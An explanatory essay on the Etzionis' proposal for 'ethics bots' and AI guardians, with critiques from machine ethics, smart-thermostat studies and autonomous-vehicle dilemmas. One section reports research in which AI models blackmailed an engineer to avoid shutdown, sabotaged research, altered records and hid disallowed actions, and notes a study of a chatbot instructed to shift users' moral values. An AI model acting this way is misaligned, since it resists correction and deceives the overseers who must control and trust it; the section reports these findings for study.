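# Ethics Bots: Amitai and Oren Etzioni's Proposal to Guide AI by Its Users' Moral Preferences

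## Why did the Etzionis think machines should not be taught ethics?

An ethics bot is a program that would infer a person's moral preferences from records of their behavior, then instruct their machines to follow those preferences. Amitai Etzioni, a sociologist at George Washington University, and his son Oren Etzioni, a computer scientist at the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, developed the idea in four papers published in 2016 and 2017. *AI Assisted Ethics* (2016) introduced the bot. *Keeping AI Legal* (2016) and *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* (2016) dealt with AI guardians, the Etzionis' name for AI programs that oversee other AI programs, which include ethics bots.

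Machine ethics tries to enable machines to weigh moral considerations in their decisions. Its advocates hold that driverless cars and care robots will need this ability because they act without asking anyone. In the fourth paper, *Incorporating Ethics into Artificial Intelligence*, Etzioni and Etzioni (2017) replied that law and personal choice, on which people have relied for millennia, can deal with a very significant part of the moral questions such machines raise. They therefore saw "little need to teach machines ethics", a conclusion that depends on how many of these questions law and personal choice can settle. They also doubted that anyone could do it, and drew on arguments about moral theory, learning and the nature of machines to claim that it is close to impossible.

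In *AI Assisted Ethics*, the Etzionis wrote that the programs guiding smart machines must contain substantial moral components if the machines are not to behave amorally. Their 2017 paper proposes nearly the same mechanism, an ethics bot that passes the owner's preferences to the car, but describes it differently. In the later description, the owner and the legislature make the moral decisions and the car only complies. A reader could accept that description and still think that somebody has put some ethics into the car.

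### Principles from above, examples from below

In a top-down approach, programmers give a machine moral principles or a moral theory, and the machine derives its choices from them. Examples include the Ten Commandments, Isaac Asimov's fictional Laws of Robotics, Kant's categorical imperative and utilitarianism. The Etzionis object that every such theory will at some point lead to a choice that many people find unacceptable. Benjamin Constant pointed out in 1797 that a strict Kantian ban on lying would require a person to tell a murderer where his intended victim is. A car that minimizes damage might steer into the cheaper of two vehicles when it has to hit one. Utilitarians also disagree about their own theory. Bentham and Mill differed over whether some pleasures rank higher than others, and nobody has settled how far ahead to count consequences, or for whom. The Etzionis say people manage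 without a settled theory because they absorb values from those who raise them, revise those values into a personal mix, and cope with nuance that programmers find hard to code.

Constant's example counts against a rule without exceptions, but machine ethicists need not program such a rule. Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, who launched machine ethics as a research program, explain their alternative in an interview, *Towards Moral Machines* (Anderson, Anderson and colleagues, 2021). They follow the philosopher W. D. Ross in treating every duty as prima facie, meaning that a stronger duty can override it in a particular case. In an early test, their system had to decide whether a health worker should accept a competent adult patient's refusal of a recommended treatment or try again to change the patient's mind. It scored three duties, to respect the patient's autonomy, to avoid harm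 and to do good, on a scale from −2 (a serious violation) to +2 (maximal satisfaction). From several cases with clear answers, it inferred the general principle that the health worker should challenge a refusal that is not fully autonomous if there is either any violation of the duty to avoid harm or a severe violation of the duty to do good.

The Andersons later built GenEth, a tool ethicists can use to work out principles for other domains in a similar way. Yu, Shen and colleagues (2018) describe it in *Building Ethics into Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of technical methods. Such work shows that a machine can apply a moral principle without a complete moral theory. The medical result is narrow, though, because it covers only one type of dilemma, three duties, and cases where the answer was already clear, and the Etzionis' difficulty remains where experts disagree.

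In a bottom-up approach, the machine learns moral conduct from examples of human behavior, without being given principles. The Etzionis grant that machines can learn to drive this way. An early vehicle at Carnegie Mellon University could follow a highway after two or three minutes of human training, and the chipmaker NVIDIA got a car to drive itself after 72 hours of recorded driving. But they argue that learning to stop at a red light differs from learning to appreciate why a driver must take special care near a cyclist. They add that hard moral cases are too rare. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths and 77 injuries on US roads for every 100 million miles of driving, and the Etzionis estimate that a car would have to follow a person "for several lifetimes" to learn ethics from such events.

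For deaths, that is a large understatement. At one death per 92 million miles, a person who drives an assumed but ordinary 13,000 miles a year would be in a fatal crash about once in 7,000 years, and in a crash causing injury about once in 100 years. These figures are rough because the official rates count people killed and hurt, not crashes, and because in many crashes nobody has time to choose anything.

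The calculation assumes, however, that the car learns from one driver. A million cars covering the same distance would together account for about 140 deaths and 10,000 injuries a year, and a manufacturer can pool their records. Moral lessons also arise on ordinary journeys, as in the Etzionis' own example of how much care to take near a cyclist. So although the rarity of crashes is a good argument against having a car learn only from its owner, it is a weak argument against learning from examples in general.

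The Etzionis have a better argument against pooling, which is that observation teaches a machine what is common, and what is common may be wrong. Cars that copied millions of drivers might well speed, tailgate and engage in road rage. Drivers in an emergency may act on reflex, which carries no moral lesson. Even people's stated wishes are a doubtful guide, since most respondents in a survey by Jean-François Bonnefon, Azim Shariff and Iyad Rahwan wanted other people's cars to save the greater number and their own to protect them. The objection applies directly to some real methods. Yu and colleagues describe one that rewards a learning program for ethical decisions, which it identifies from records of human conduct by assuming that most of that conduct is ethical.

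The Andersons share the worry. "We are not ideal beings!" says Susan Leigh Anderson, who objects to modeling machines on human behavior. Neither mentions the Etzionis in the interview, and they draw the opposite conclusion, that machines should learn from the considered judgments of ethicists. The Etzionis hardly examine this possibility. People don't always do what they judge right on reflection, and a driver who speeds every morning may think speeding is wrong. A critic could also apply the complaint about common behavior to the ethics bot, since it learns from its owner's conduct. The Etzionis answer that the bot would deal only with choices the law leaves open.

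### Autonomy, tools and partners

The Etzionis considered these difficulties minor compared with the question of whether a machine could be a moral agent, a being that can make moral decisions and be responsible for them. They thought much of the confusion came from the word "autonomous," and they treated autonomy as a matter of degree. A hammer has none, because outside causes such as the user's poor eyesight fully explain a missed nail. A simple navigation device that ranks routes by a rule its makers wrote has very little. One that detects an accident ahead and reroutes has more. AI can make a machine more autonomous still, but the Etzionis did not consider this moral autonomy. They cited the military ethicist George Lucas, who notes that a Roomba vacuum cleaner and a Patriot missile both carry out missions with minimal oversight, but neither can abandon its mission on moral grounds.

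The Etzionis rightly argue that a machine with more freedom of action has more ways to do harm and so needs guidance, but that it does not follow that the machine can supply this guidance itself. They say less about which attributes a moral agent must have. The closest they come is to remark that machines are poor at caring about the people they serve. An elder care robot, for example, can remind a patient to take her medicine but cannot comfort her in grief. The Etzionis assume that engineers would find such attributes very difficult to implant, but they offer little argument for this.

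Since machines lack moral agency, the Etzionis conclude that a misbehaving car is a faulty tool. Rewiring an autonomous person's brain would be horrifying, but reprogramming a car wrongs nobody, because the car feels no pain or shame and has no dignity to violate. When a car starts to speed, it therefore makes sense to ask how to reprogram it, not how to help it acquire better values. The Etzionis add that even people with a developed sense of right and wrong misbehave, and that society then imposes curfews and jail terms as well as moral lessons. This argument establishes that engineers may constrain a machine as tightly as they like, but not which constraints they should choose. For a machine that meets situations its makers did not foresee, that choice may require something much like moral principles.

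The Etzionis also divide AI by its purpose. "AI minds" reason and decide as people do, or better, and are meant to replace them. "AI partners" assist people, within limits that people set or under their close supervision. Their example of a mind was Google's car without a steering wheel or brake pedal, and their example of a partner was Tesla's autopilot, which required drivers to keep their hands on the wheel. They recommend building partners and leaving moral decisions to the humans involved. They concede that if machines come to replace humans and truly act on their own, the machines will have to make moral decisions, and people will have to treat them as if they were moral agents with at least some responsibility for their acts. By the Etzionis' own classification, this applies to the fully driverless car, the leading example of their paper. They expected the line between minds and partners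 to blur as partners improved, so their case against teaching ethics was strongest for machines with a person close at hand.

### Replies from philosophers

In *Making Moral Machines*, Formosa and Ryan defend building artificial moral agents. They are answering two other critics, Aimee van Wynsberghe and Scott Robbins, and cite the Etzionis only for a definition of autonomy, but their case applies here too. Much of it depends on their modest definition of an artificial moral agent as a machine that takes in its surroundings, makes ethical judgments and acts on them in new situations without real-time human input. It must represent moral considerations explicitly, but it need not be conscious or have free will. A car that counted the pedestrians in each lane and swerved toward the smaller number, on the grounds that this maximizes happiness, would qualify, and Formosa and Ryan think engineers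 could probably build a simple version now. The Etzionis require far more of a moral agent, so the two sides can disagree about whether machines can be moral while agreeing about what any given machine can do.

Their substantive disagreement is about whether machines need to make moral judgments. Van Wynsberghe and Robbins want safe machines instead of moral ones. Formosa and Ryan reply that safety is not enough when a machine must weigh one person's safety against another's, when doing nothing lets someone come to harm, or when safety conflicts with another value. If no human can step in quickly or sensibly, the machine has to judge. Their usual example is a collision, which the Etzionis dismiss as an outlier. A patient refusing medicine from a care robot is harder to dismiss, because such refusals are an everyday part of care. A robot built only for safety would press her to take it every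 time, while one that respects her choice has to weigh that choice against the danger to her health.

Formosa and Ryan do not see moral disagreement as much of a problem, since people make moral decisions all the time without first agreeing on a theory. They also reject the idea that a machine that makes moral judgments must take the blame. A dog's owner can be responsible for what the dog does without fully controlling it, and regulation could likewise make a car's maker or owner responsible for what the car does. The Etzionis worried about whom to ticket when a driverless car speeds, but on this view legislators can decide this whether or not the car makes moral judgments.

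Robert Sparrow, a philosopher at Monash University, agrees with the Etzionis' main point for different reasons, though he does not cite them. In *Why machines cannot be moral*, Sparrow (2021) asks the reader to imagine Adam, who must decide whether doctors should go on treating his comatose father. Adam consults an app that reproduces the advice of a panel of ethicists, does what it suggests and sleeps soundly. Nobody would object if he had used an app to work out a mortgage, but here his thinking seems shallow, and if he later regrets the decision, the remorse will be his. Drawing on the philosopher Raimond Gaita, Sparrow concludes that a moral dilemma belongs to a particular person in a way that a sum does not. He also argues that the authority of moral advice depends on the life of the person who gives it. A machine has no such life and cannot feel remorse, so any ethics involved in its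 use is the work of its designers and users.

The Etzionis would welcome that last conclusion, but the argument also raises a difficulty for their own proposal. If Adam cannot hand his decision to an app based on ethicists' views, he may not be able to hand it to a bot based on his own past behavior either. The difficulty seems slight for choices such as which fuel to buy, but it grows as the choices become more serious.

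### Language models and written principles

In 2017, the claim that machines can hardly be taught ethics rested mostly on argument. Developers of large language models, programs that learn from vast quantities of text and can now also carry out tasks with software tools, have since tested it. The AI company Anthropic trains its model Claude partly on a "constitution," a 20,000-word account of the values and character the model should have. Amanda Askell, who works at Anthropic, discusses the constitution in an episode of the podcast *Scaling Laws* (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell 2026).

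*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with this kind of training. The researchers placed a model in fictional situations where it could reach a goal by unethical means, such as blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. Claude Sonnet 4 acted unethically in 22 percent of trials, averaged over tests of blackmail, research sabotage and framing someone for a crime. The researchers then trained it further on various sets of sample responses, measuring the size of each set in tokens, which are words or pieces of words.

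| Further training | Size of set | Unethical conduct |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Refusals in scenarios much like the tests | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar scenarios, with more reasoning about ethics in the responses | about 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same method, with more data | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face dilemmas of their own | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

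The last row matters most for the Etzionis' claim. In that set, the model only advised people who faced temptations, in line with the constitution, yet the training also improved its behavior in situations where it had to act itself. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit the constitution more closely, the rate was 19 percent, so the benefit came largely from the quality of the answers. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the constitution together with stories about well-behaved AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65 to 19 percent. In further runs, the gains from training on such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards.

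These methods combine written principles with learning from examples, and they get results that the Etzionis thought highly implausible. They also weaken the comparison with a faulty tool. Anthropic's researchers treated the blackmail as a malfunction, looked for its cause and retrained the model, much as the Etzionis advised for a speeding car. But examples of good behavior alone did little, and the researchers fixed the problem by teaching the model why some actions are better than others. None of this makes Claude a moral agent in the Etzionis' sense or answers Sparrow's argument, but it does show that a machine can learn to apply moral principles in situations unlike those it trained on.

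How reliably it does so is unclear. Kutasov and colleagues found that training on scenarios close to the tests improved test scores without reducing misconduct on separate audits, and they cannot rule out harmful conduct in untested situations. In later case studies, Anthropic found AI agents altering records and hiding a code change in new simulated settings, despite the progress on blackmail. Lindsey (2026), who works at Anthropic, writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training, which is meant to give a model good values and conduct, often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. He also reports that Claude and other systems have directed cyber exploits at real people and tried to cover up disallowed actions. His team is therefore working on ways to monitor a model's internal activity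 directly, since what the model writes may no longer reveal enough. The evidence better supports the Etzionis' view that machines need outside supervision than their view that teaching them ethics is hardly possible.

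## How would an ethics bot work?

An ethics bot would start by collecting records of what a person does. Etzioni and Etzioni wanted it to analyze many thousands of items, some public on the internet and others stored on the person's computer and devices. Advertisers already use similar programs to work out what people like from what they buy and read, but an ethics bot would send its results to the person's own machines. The Etzionis preferred records of conduct because people describe themselves inaccurately. In 2016, they gave the example of someone who claims to attend church regularly but, according to the records, plays golf during the service.

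The bot would then infer the person's moral preferences. In the Etzionis' main example, it finds that someone drives a Prius, buys recycled paper, prefers local food, never buys Styrofoam cups and gives to the Sierra Club, an American environmental organization. It infers that she places a high value on protecting the environment, so it instructs her driverless car to buy environmentally friendly fuel, run the air conditioning only in hot weather and turn off the engine at stops.

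The same profile would guide her other machines, since the Etzionis assumed that people bring the same basic values to everything they do. In *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values*, the bot also tells a person's financial program to invest in green companies and make an annual donation to the Sierra Club. The bot would follow a selfish owner's preferences too. His shopping program would look for low prices and good quality no matter how badly the sellers treated their workers, and his financial program would give to charity only when tax deductions or goodwill made up for the gift. The bot would update each profile at regular intervals, and owners could override its instructions.

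### From records to instructions

The Etzionis gave no algorithm for the inference, but one option is Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose 30 percent of people care strongly about the environment. Before the bot looks at any records, the odds that its owner is one of them are 3 to 7. Each sign the bot finds in the records multiplies the odds by the sign's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common the sign is among people who care strongly than among everyone else.

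| Sign | Likelihood ratio | Odds | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | – | 3 to 7 | 30% |
| Drives a Prius | 3 | 9 to 7 | 56% |
| Buys recycled paper | 2 | 18 to 7 | 72% |
| Gives to the Sierra Club | 10 | 180 to 7 | 96% |

Multiplying the ratios is correct only if the signs are independent, meaning that within each of the two groups, people who show one sign are no more likely to show another. Real signs are seldom independent. A person may drive a Prius and buy recycled paper because all her neighbors do, and the bot would count that one cause twice. If the other two signs added no information beyond the donation, the odds would be only 30 to 7, a probability of 81 percent. With thousands of overlapping records, a bot that treated them as independent could become almost certain from very little evidence.

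Even with an accurate probability, the bot would need information about how much comfort, time or money its owner would give up for the environment before it could decide when to turn on the car's air conditioning. The Etzionis' example skips this step and goes straight from the value to the settings. They acknowledged that much remained to be done, since even programs that recommend films and books were still imperfect, and they called ethics bots a research agenda.

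### Why not ask people?

The Etzionis proposed the bot after rejecting simpler ways of giving machines moral guidance, such as programming them with the values of the community. People belong to several communities with different values, and those who agree on a general value often disagree about how to apply it. Many people want to protect the environment, for example, but disagree about how much cars may pollute or whether to drive below the speed limit to save fuel. The Etzionis argue that opinion polls would not settle such questions because the answers vary with the wording and order of the questions and with who asks them. The same people may also answer the same question differently the second time.

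Another option was to let each owner choose from a menu. Tesla already let drivers set the distance to the car ahead. But the Etzionis expected long menus to exhaust people, especially once they owned many smart machines. They noted that users had complained about the complexity of Facebook's five main privacy settings, and that a Google representative had spoken of offering up to a hundred. Studies of retirement saving, organ donation and consumer technology found that most people keep the default, even when the choice is a simple one between two options. People who do choose tend to simplify. A donor may look at a charity's cause and reputation but ignore how much it spends on itself, whereas a bot could consider everything the donor cares about.

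The argument from defaults also creates a problem for the bot, because owners who never change a factory setting may never correct the bot's mistakes either. The right to override the bot helps only owners who notice that something is wrong.

Exosoul, a project at the University of L'Aquila in Italy, takes a middle course between menus and surveillance. It aims to give people a software "exoskeleton" that manages their dealings with the digital world according to their own ethics. This resembles an ethics bot, but the researchers ask people about their preferences. In the method from *On Representing Humans' Soft-Ethics Preferences As Dispositions* (2024), users say whether they would take a certain action in a given situation, then justify the answer by scoring four considerations from 1 to 5. In *Individual ethics and dispositions in the digital world*, Inverardi and Troquard (2026) use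 such answers to model a person's tendencies to act in particular ways. This approach takes more effort than the Etzionis wanted from owners, and it depends on what people say they would do. But it also records their reasons, which a list of purchases leaves out.

### The Nest thermostat

The Etzionis offered one working example, the smart thermostat made by Nest, which more than a million people had used by 2017. It observed a household for a week to learn what temperatures the residents liked. It then kept the home at those temperatures when its motion sensor detected someone and saved energy when the house was empty. The Etzionis called it a very simple ethics bot because it assessed people's preferences and applied them to a machine.

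But a temperature preference need not be a moral one. The Etzionis replied that the thermostat lets people choose how environmentally conscious to be. That is true, but the thermostat records only the temperature. A household that keeps its home at 64°F may want to limit its emissions or its bills, or may just like cool rooms. Someone saving money might want the car to buy the cheapest fuel, while an environmentalist might want the cleanest, so a bot instructing both the thermostat and the car would have to identify the reason for the setting. The thermostat also learns from everyone in the home, whereas an ethics bot is supposed to represent one person, and the Etzionis do not explain what it should do when family members disagree. Nest's device shows that a machine can learn a habit and act on it, which is only part of what an ethics bot would have to do.

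To save energy, Nest also tried setting temperatures up to two degrees away from what people preferred. The Etzionis report that many people rejected the change, and they use this to illustrate the right to override. The company had added its own goal, saving energy, to the preferences the thermostat had learned. A real ethics bot would do this only for owners who shared that goal, but some of them might object too, since people who support environmental groups like the Sierra Club may still want a warm living room.

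Users seem to have accepted gentler changes more readily. Nest Labs' *Seasonal Savings* (2013) describes a feature that adjusts a thermostat's schedule over several weeks until it uses 5 to 10 percent less heating and cooling on average. Google explains that if a user turns the temperature back up, the thermostat makes smaller changes the following week. SoCalGas' *Advice No. 5028-A*, a gas utility's filing, cites Nest's own analysis of a 2015 trial in Massachusetts, in which 54 percent of eligible thermostats completed the program and participants' settings fell by an average of 1.3°F.

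Companies that sell smart thermostats have an interest in such results, and independent evidence is less favorable. In *The Human Perils of Scaling Smart Technologies*, Brandon, Clapp and colleagues (2022) studied 1,385 California households that had volunteered for an experiment. They offered a free Honeywell smart thermostat to a randomly chosen half, while the others kept their old ones. Over 18 months, they found no statistically significant effect on energy use. They estimated that electricity use fell by 0.09 percent and gas use rose by 1.7 percent, whereas engineers had used models to predict savings of 1.3 percent for electricity and 4 percent for gas. The gas estimate is precise enough to rule out the predicted saving, but judging by the paper's standard errors, the electricity estimate is not.

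Brandon and colleagues blame the users. Records from 372 homes show that people programmed energy-saving schedules, broadly in line with official advice, then overrode them about 1.7 times a day, usually in ways that used more energy. This explanation is plausible but less secure than the main result. Households that programmed their thermostats more often than the median used about 8 percent less gas than the control group, but those that overrode them less often showed no such saving, and neither comparison was randomized.

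People interfered less in a later experiment. In *Smart Thermostats, Automation, and Time-Varying Prices*, Blonz, Palmer and colleagues (2025) studied 2,133 Ontario homes that already had Ecobee thermostats. A random group was encouraged to turn on a feature that let the home grow warmer on summer afternoons, when electricity cost most. In homes that turned it on as a result, air conditioners ran 88 percent less during those hours than in the control group, and residents' average discomfort rose by only about 0.2°F. People overrode their thermostats during peak hours on about 5 percent of summer days. That figure is not directly comparable with the Californian one, which covers the whole day and includes heating. The Ontario households also had a financial reason to cooperate, and many were out when their homes warmed up.

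The Ontario users could choose how aggressively the feature saved energy, on a scale from 1 to 5 with a default of 4. The average setting stayed just below 4, and 72 percent of users had the same setting nearly six months after signing up as they had at the start. These figures fit the Etzionis' view that people rarely change settings. They also suggest that one slider may be enough for a narrow choice, without a program that infers its owner's character.

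### Self-examination and self-restraint

The Californian households expressed one preference when they programmed an efficient schedule and another when they felt cold. An ethics bot that learned from behavior would find both in its records and have to choose which to follow. Two further uses that the Etzionis proposed in 2016 depend on this choice.

In the first, the bot would help its owner examine his own conduct. People often judge themselves too harshly or too kindly, and a bot could show them how their conduct compared with that of others in their community and whether it was improving. A man might learn that over ten years he had given less to charity than he thought, and tell his financial app to give more. A bot that inferred his preferences only from his past conduct would have kept giving too little, so it must also accept what he says he wants.

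A bot that comments on its owner's character might change the values it is supposed to read. *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) describes an experiment in which a chatbot posing as a neutral ethics coach produced lasting shifts in how people rated immoral acts. The researchers had instructed the chatbot to influence people, which an honest ethics bot would not try to do. But comparing a person with their neighbors can also pressure them, and a bot that updated itself would record any resulting change as the owner's own preference.

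The other use was advance commitment. Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast so that he could not give in to the Sirens. Similarly, a driver who knew his own temper could have the bot tell his car to refuse any override he attempted in a fit of road rage, or to mute the horn if he blew it long, hard and often. This limits the Etzionis' promise that people could override the bot at any point, because an instruction the driver gave while calm can now block one he gives while angry. *Keeping AI Legal* (Etzioni and Etzioni 2016) suggests that a program could assess each override and reject dangerous ones. That would deal with road rage, but it does not cover harmless lapses. For example, the Etzionis do not say whether a bot asked to keep the heating low should refuse to raise it when the user later feels cold.

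### Privacy

A program that sums up a person's moral character from thousands of records would interest employers, insurers and thieves. The Etzionis recognized this danger. They expected owners to encrypt their bots and to call for laws that, as with medical records, would bar anyone from reading a bot without its owner's written permission. They added that nobody would have to use one. Their main reply, though, was that most of the information was already available. The data broker Acxiom held files on most Americans, with up to 1,500 items per person, and sold them. The Etzionis argued that if companies could use such records to influence people, a person had little to lose by using them for her own purposes.

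This reply covers only part of the objection. The bot would also search its owner's computer, which may hold much that no broker has seen, and would produce a revealing new document, the profile. In *Keeping AI Legal*, the Etzionis imagine a bank's program inferring that a customer has cancer from her purchases of a wig, a lot of soap and some vitamins. They want legislatures to ban the use of nonsensitive information to infer sensitive information. An ethics bot would do something similar when it inferred moral convictions from paper and cups. But the Etzionis were writing about surveillance, whereas an owner who adopts a bot agrees to its inferences. The two proposals are therefore compatible if the ban allows for consent, though consent would not protect the profile from theft.

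### AI guardians

The ethics bot was one of several AI guardians. The Etzionis thought people needed their help to oversee other AI systems because those systems keep learning after release, may depart from their makers' instructions, and reach decisions by steps that nobody can follow.

| Guardian | Task | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Interrogator | Finds out why a system acted as it did | Determines whether sabotage, a design flaw or the drone's own AI caused a series of crashes |
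| Auditor | Reviews a system's decisions | Checks a hospital program's advice on treating patients in intensive care |
| Monitor | Keeps a learning system within the law | Stops a car from copying drivers who speed |
| Enforcer | Acts on breaches of rules | Warns a military contractor about weak cyber defenses, then alerts its clients if it does nothing |
| Ethics bot | Applies the user's moral preferences | Tells a car whether to save fuel or drive as fast as the law allows |

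Only the ethics bot serves the user's values, and it does so on matters that the law leaves open. *Designing AI Systems that Obey Our Laws and Values* distinguishes the user from the owner, the programmer and the government, whose values the bot should not follow. The distinction matters for a driverless taxi, which a company owns and many people use. Each passenger would presumably bring her own bot, and the taxi would have to follow its instructions.

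The same article compares guardians to a circuit breaker, which is far simpler than the electrical system it protects but reliable enough to shut it down. The comparison suits a monitor that checks a car's speed against the limit better than it suits an ethics bot, since interpreting a person's life from her records may be harder than driving her car. The article also proposes that researchers collect ethical dilemmas, label them with the desired outcomes, and use them to train programs. Somebody would have to decide which outcomes were desirable, and the method is close to the bottom-up machine ethics that the Etzionis rejected a year later.

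Humans would have the final say over the guardians and the systems they oversee, through an on and off switch for each. The Etzionis admitted they had no new answer to the old question of who guards the guardians, and considered an accessible off switch the best available safeguard. An owner could use it to stop a bot that had misjudged her, but only if she noticed the mistake.

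## Can the law and the owner's choice settle what a machine should do?

The Etzionis divided the moral choices a machine faces between lawmakers and owners. A driverless car must halt at a stop sign because legislators have already decided the matter, so neither the car nor its owner needs to deliberate. The law also covers speeding, tailgating, littering and leaving the scene of a crash. The owner decides whether to pick up a hitchhiker, help a stranded motorist or lend the car to a friend, and the ethics bot would instruct the car on these choices. The state enforces legal duties with tow trucks, fines and jail. Other people encourage good personal choices with praise and shame, which may work less well on an owner who never knew what the bot had chosen.

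Etzioni and Etzioni thought that advocates of machine ethics exaggerate how much a machine must decide, because they treat questions that legislatures have settled as open. They considered the objection that a bot might find that its owner speeds through school zones and order the car to do the same. They answered that the bot has no authority over the speed limit and deals only with choices that society has ruled, "rightly or wrongly," not to be significantly harmful.

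This settles the school zone case, but "rightly or wrongly" implies that society can be mistaken. When it is, the bot will carry out a preference that is lawful but harmful. The answer also assumes that if no law covers something, somebody has considered it and judged it harmless. Legislators may instead have failed to agree, never thought about it, or decided that police could not prove a violation.

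### The pedestrian's margin

The Etzionis acknowledged that many choices mix law and personal values. The law often requires cars to yield to pedestrians, but drivers with strong respect for others give pedestrians more room than the law demands. The Etzionis therefore wanted the ethics bot to determine whether a car should do little more than the law requires or leave a wide margin.

In this example, the bot applies the owner's values to a risk that someone else bears. A considerate owner's car might leave six feet of space when passing a woman, while an impatient owner's car might leave three. She has no say and cannot tell which car is coming. If the extra three feet make her safer, the law allows the owner a choice that can harm her.

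The Etzionis could reply that the bot makes nothing worse, since human drivers already differ in how much room they leave pedestrians. But a person's driving varies with mood and attention, whereas a car would apply its setting to every pedestrian it passed. Legislators could also regulate a car's margin more easily than a person's, since a car measures distances and can record them. If they required a wider margin, the law and the owner's choice would again settle what the car should do, but only because the law would now decide part of what the Etzionis had left to the bot.

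The difficulty also arises away from crosswalks. Krügel and Uhl (2022), in *The risk ethics of autonomous vehicles*, argue that driverless cars distribute risks among road users in regular traffic, whether or not anyone designs them to, and that simple rules such as hitting the brakes do not avoid the moral question. For example, a car that moves away from a cyclist may move closer to oncoming traffic. Their general argument also applies to any machine whose owner's values determine how it drives.

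### Lawful and unlawful overrides

In *Keeping AI Legal*, the Etzionis allowed exceptions to the law. They wanted passengers to be able to stop a car to help people trapped in a burning vehicle, or to exceed the speed limit on the way to a hospital. They repeated the medical exception in *Should Artificial Intelligence Be Regulated?*, a 2017 article in *Issues in Science and Technology*. They reasoned that free societies rarely stop people from modifying their own tools and usually punish misuse afterward. They also proposed a program that would reject dangerous overrides and pull the car over.

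That program would need to distinguish a heart attack from a late appointment, and then weigh the patient's need against the danger to everyone along the route. Neither the speed limit nor the owner's past conduct settles this. The machine must either exercise some moral judgment or act on the passenger's word and leave the courts to deal with the consequences. The Etzionis' preference for punishment after the fact suggests they would mostly trust the passenger.

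In the same article, the Etzionis observe that civil societies do not seek full law enforcement. Most citizens break some law at some point, and the authorities often ignore it. The Etzionis were arguing against mass surveillance, but their point also complicates their proposal for cars, because an AI guardian that constantly checked the speed limit would bring full enforcement to driving. If police tolerate a few miles an hour over the limit, a car that obeys the written law follows a stricter rule than society applies to people, while a car that drives at the tolerated speed breaks the law. Someone must decide which speed counts as obeying the law.

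### Owners who protect themselves

Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan (2015), in *The social dilemma of autonomous vehicles*, asked what people want a driverless car to do when it cannot avoid killing someone. They ran six online surveys of US residents, each with 182 to 451 participants. In the first, 76 percent thought it more moral for a car to sacrifice its one passenger than to kill ten pedestrians. In the second, 23 percent approved of sacrificing the passenger to save one pedestrian, but approval rose with the number of lives saved.

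People were less inclined to buy such a car than to approve of it. Participants in the third survey imagined riding with a family member and rated their likelihood of buying two kinds of car on a scale up to 100. The median was 50 for a car that always protected its passengers and 19 for one that minimized deaths. In the fourth survey, people divided 100 points among different ways of programming a car. The car that would kill its passenger to save ten people received a median of 50 points for morality and 50 as a car for others to have, but only 33 as a car to buy themselves.

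The last two surveys covered regulation. Most people did not want the law to require the sacrifice, even when it would save ten lives. The median likelihood of buying a car was 59 without such a law and 21 with one. Bonnefon and colleagues therefore warned that regulation could lead to more deaths by delaying the adoption of safer cars. The participants were paid volunteers, not a representative sample, and were imagining a product they could not yet buy. Bonnefon and colleagues also cautioned that opinions might change.

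The Etzionis used this research to argue against learning ethics from the crowd, but it counts equally against letting owners set the values. A bot that served these participants faithfully would give each of them a self-protective car, although they wanted everyone else's car to minimize deaths. Their wishes about other people's cars would have no effect, because each bot instructs only its owner's machines. The Etzionis could answer that bots would not govern unavoidable crashes, which they treated separately. But the same conflict arises over how much margin a car gives a pedestrian, since a smaller margin saves the owner time by putting a stranger at greater risk.

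### The ethical knob

An ethics setting lets the user state a preference, so no program has to infer it. In *The Ethical Knob*, Contissa, Lagioia and Sartor (2017) describe a knob that sets how a car responds to an unavoidable accident. At one end of the knob the car always favors other people, at the other it always favors its passengers, and in the middle it counts every life equally.

Since real accidents involve uncertainty, the knob can also be set to positions in between. Suppose a passenger gives her own life a weight of 0.6 and a pedestrian's 0.4. Swerving has a 50 percent chance of killing her, and going straight has a 90 percent chance of killing him. The car multiplies each weight by the probability of death, which gives 0.30 for swerving and 0.36 for going straight, and swerves because that figure is lower. If the pedestrian's risk were 70 percent, his figure would fall to 0.28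 and the car would go straight, although a car that weighted the two lives equally would still swerve.

Extreme settings produce results that are hard to accept. If a passenger gave her own life a weight of 0.95 and a pedestrian's 0.05, her car would kill the pedestrian for certain to spare her a 10 percent chance of death (0.05 against 0.095). Contissa and colleagues doubt that the law should permit this. They think each legal system should limit how selfish a setting may be, and that a manufacturer should be liable if its knob goes beyond the limit.

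Their reason for giving passengers the choice is partly legal. A driver who saves his own life by harming others can often plead necessity, but a programmer who makes the same choice in advance, while in no danger himself, may not be able to. Letting the passenger choose could restore the defense, though she might still owe damages and would probably pay more for insurance if she chose a selfish setting.

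Contissa and colleagues do not discuss ethics bots, but a bot could set the knob for its owner. A legal limit on selfishness would also fit the Etzionis' division well. But to set that limit, legislators would have to decide how much more a passenger's life may count than a stranger's, a number that existing traffic law does not contain.

### One setting for everyone

According to Contissa and colleagues, Jan Gogoll and Julian Müller take the opposing view that all cars should have the same mandatory setting, which minimizes the risk of harm to people in traffic. Gogoll and Müller argue that this is in everyone's interest, even if some people would rather have a car that protects them. An invented example with two owners, Ann and Ben, shows why, using numbers that represent units of risk.

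| | Ben's car minimizes total harm | Ben's car protects Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Ann's car minimizes total harm | Ann 2, Ben 2 | Ann 4, Ben 1 |
| Ann's car protects Ann | Ann 1, Ben 4 | Ann 3, Ben 3 |

Ann lowers her own risk by one unit if her car protects her, whatever Ben does, and the same is true for Ben. So if they choose separately, each ends up with 3 units of risk instead of 2. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma. A mandatory setting lowers each owner's risk to 2, so even a selfish owner has a reason to vote for it. Ethics bots would leave them at 3, and the more accurately the bots detect their owners' wish for safety, the more reliably this would happen.

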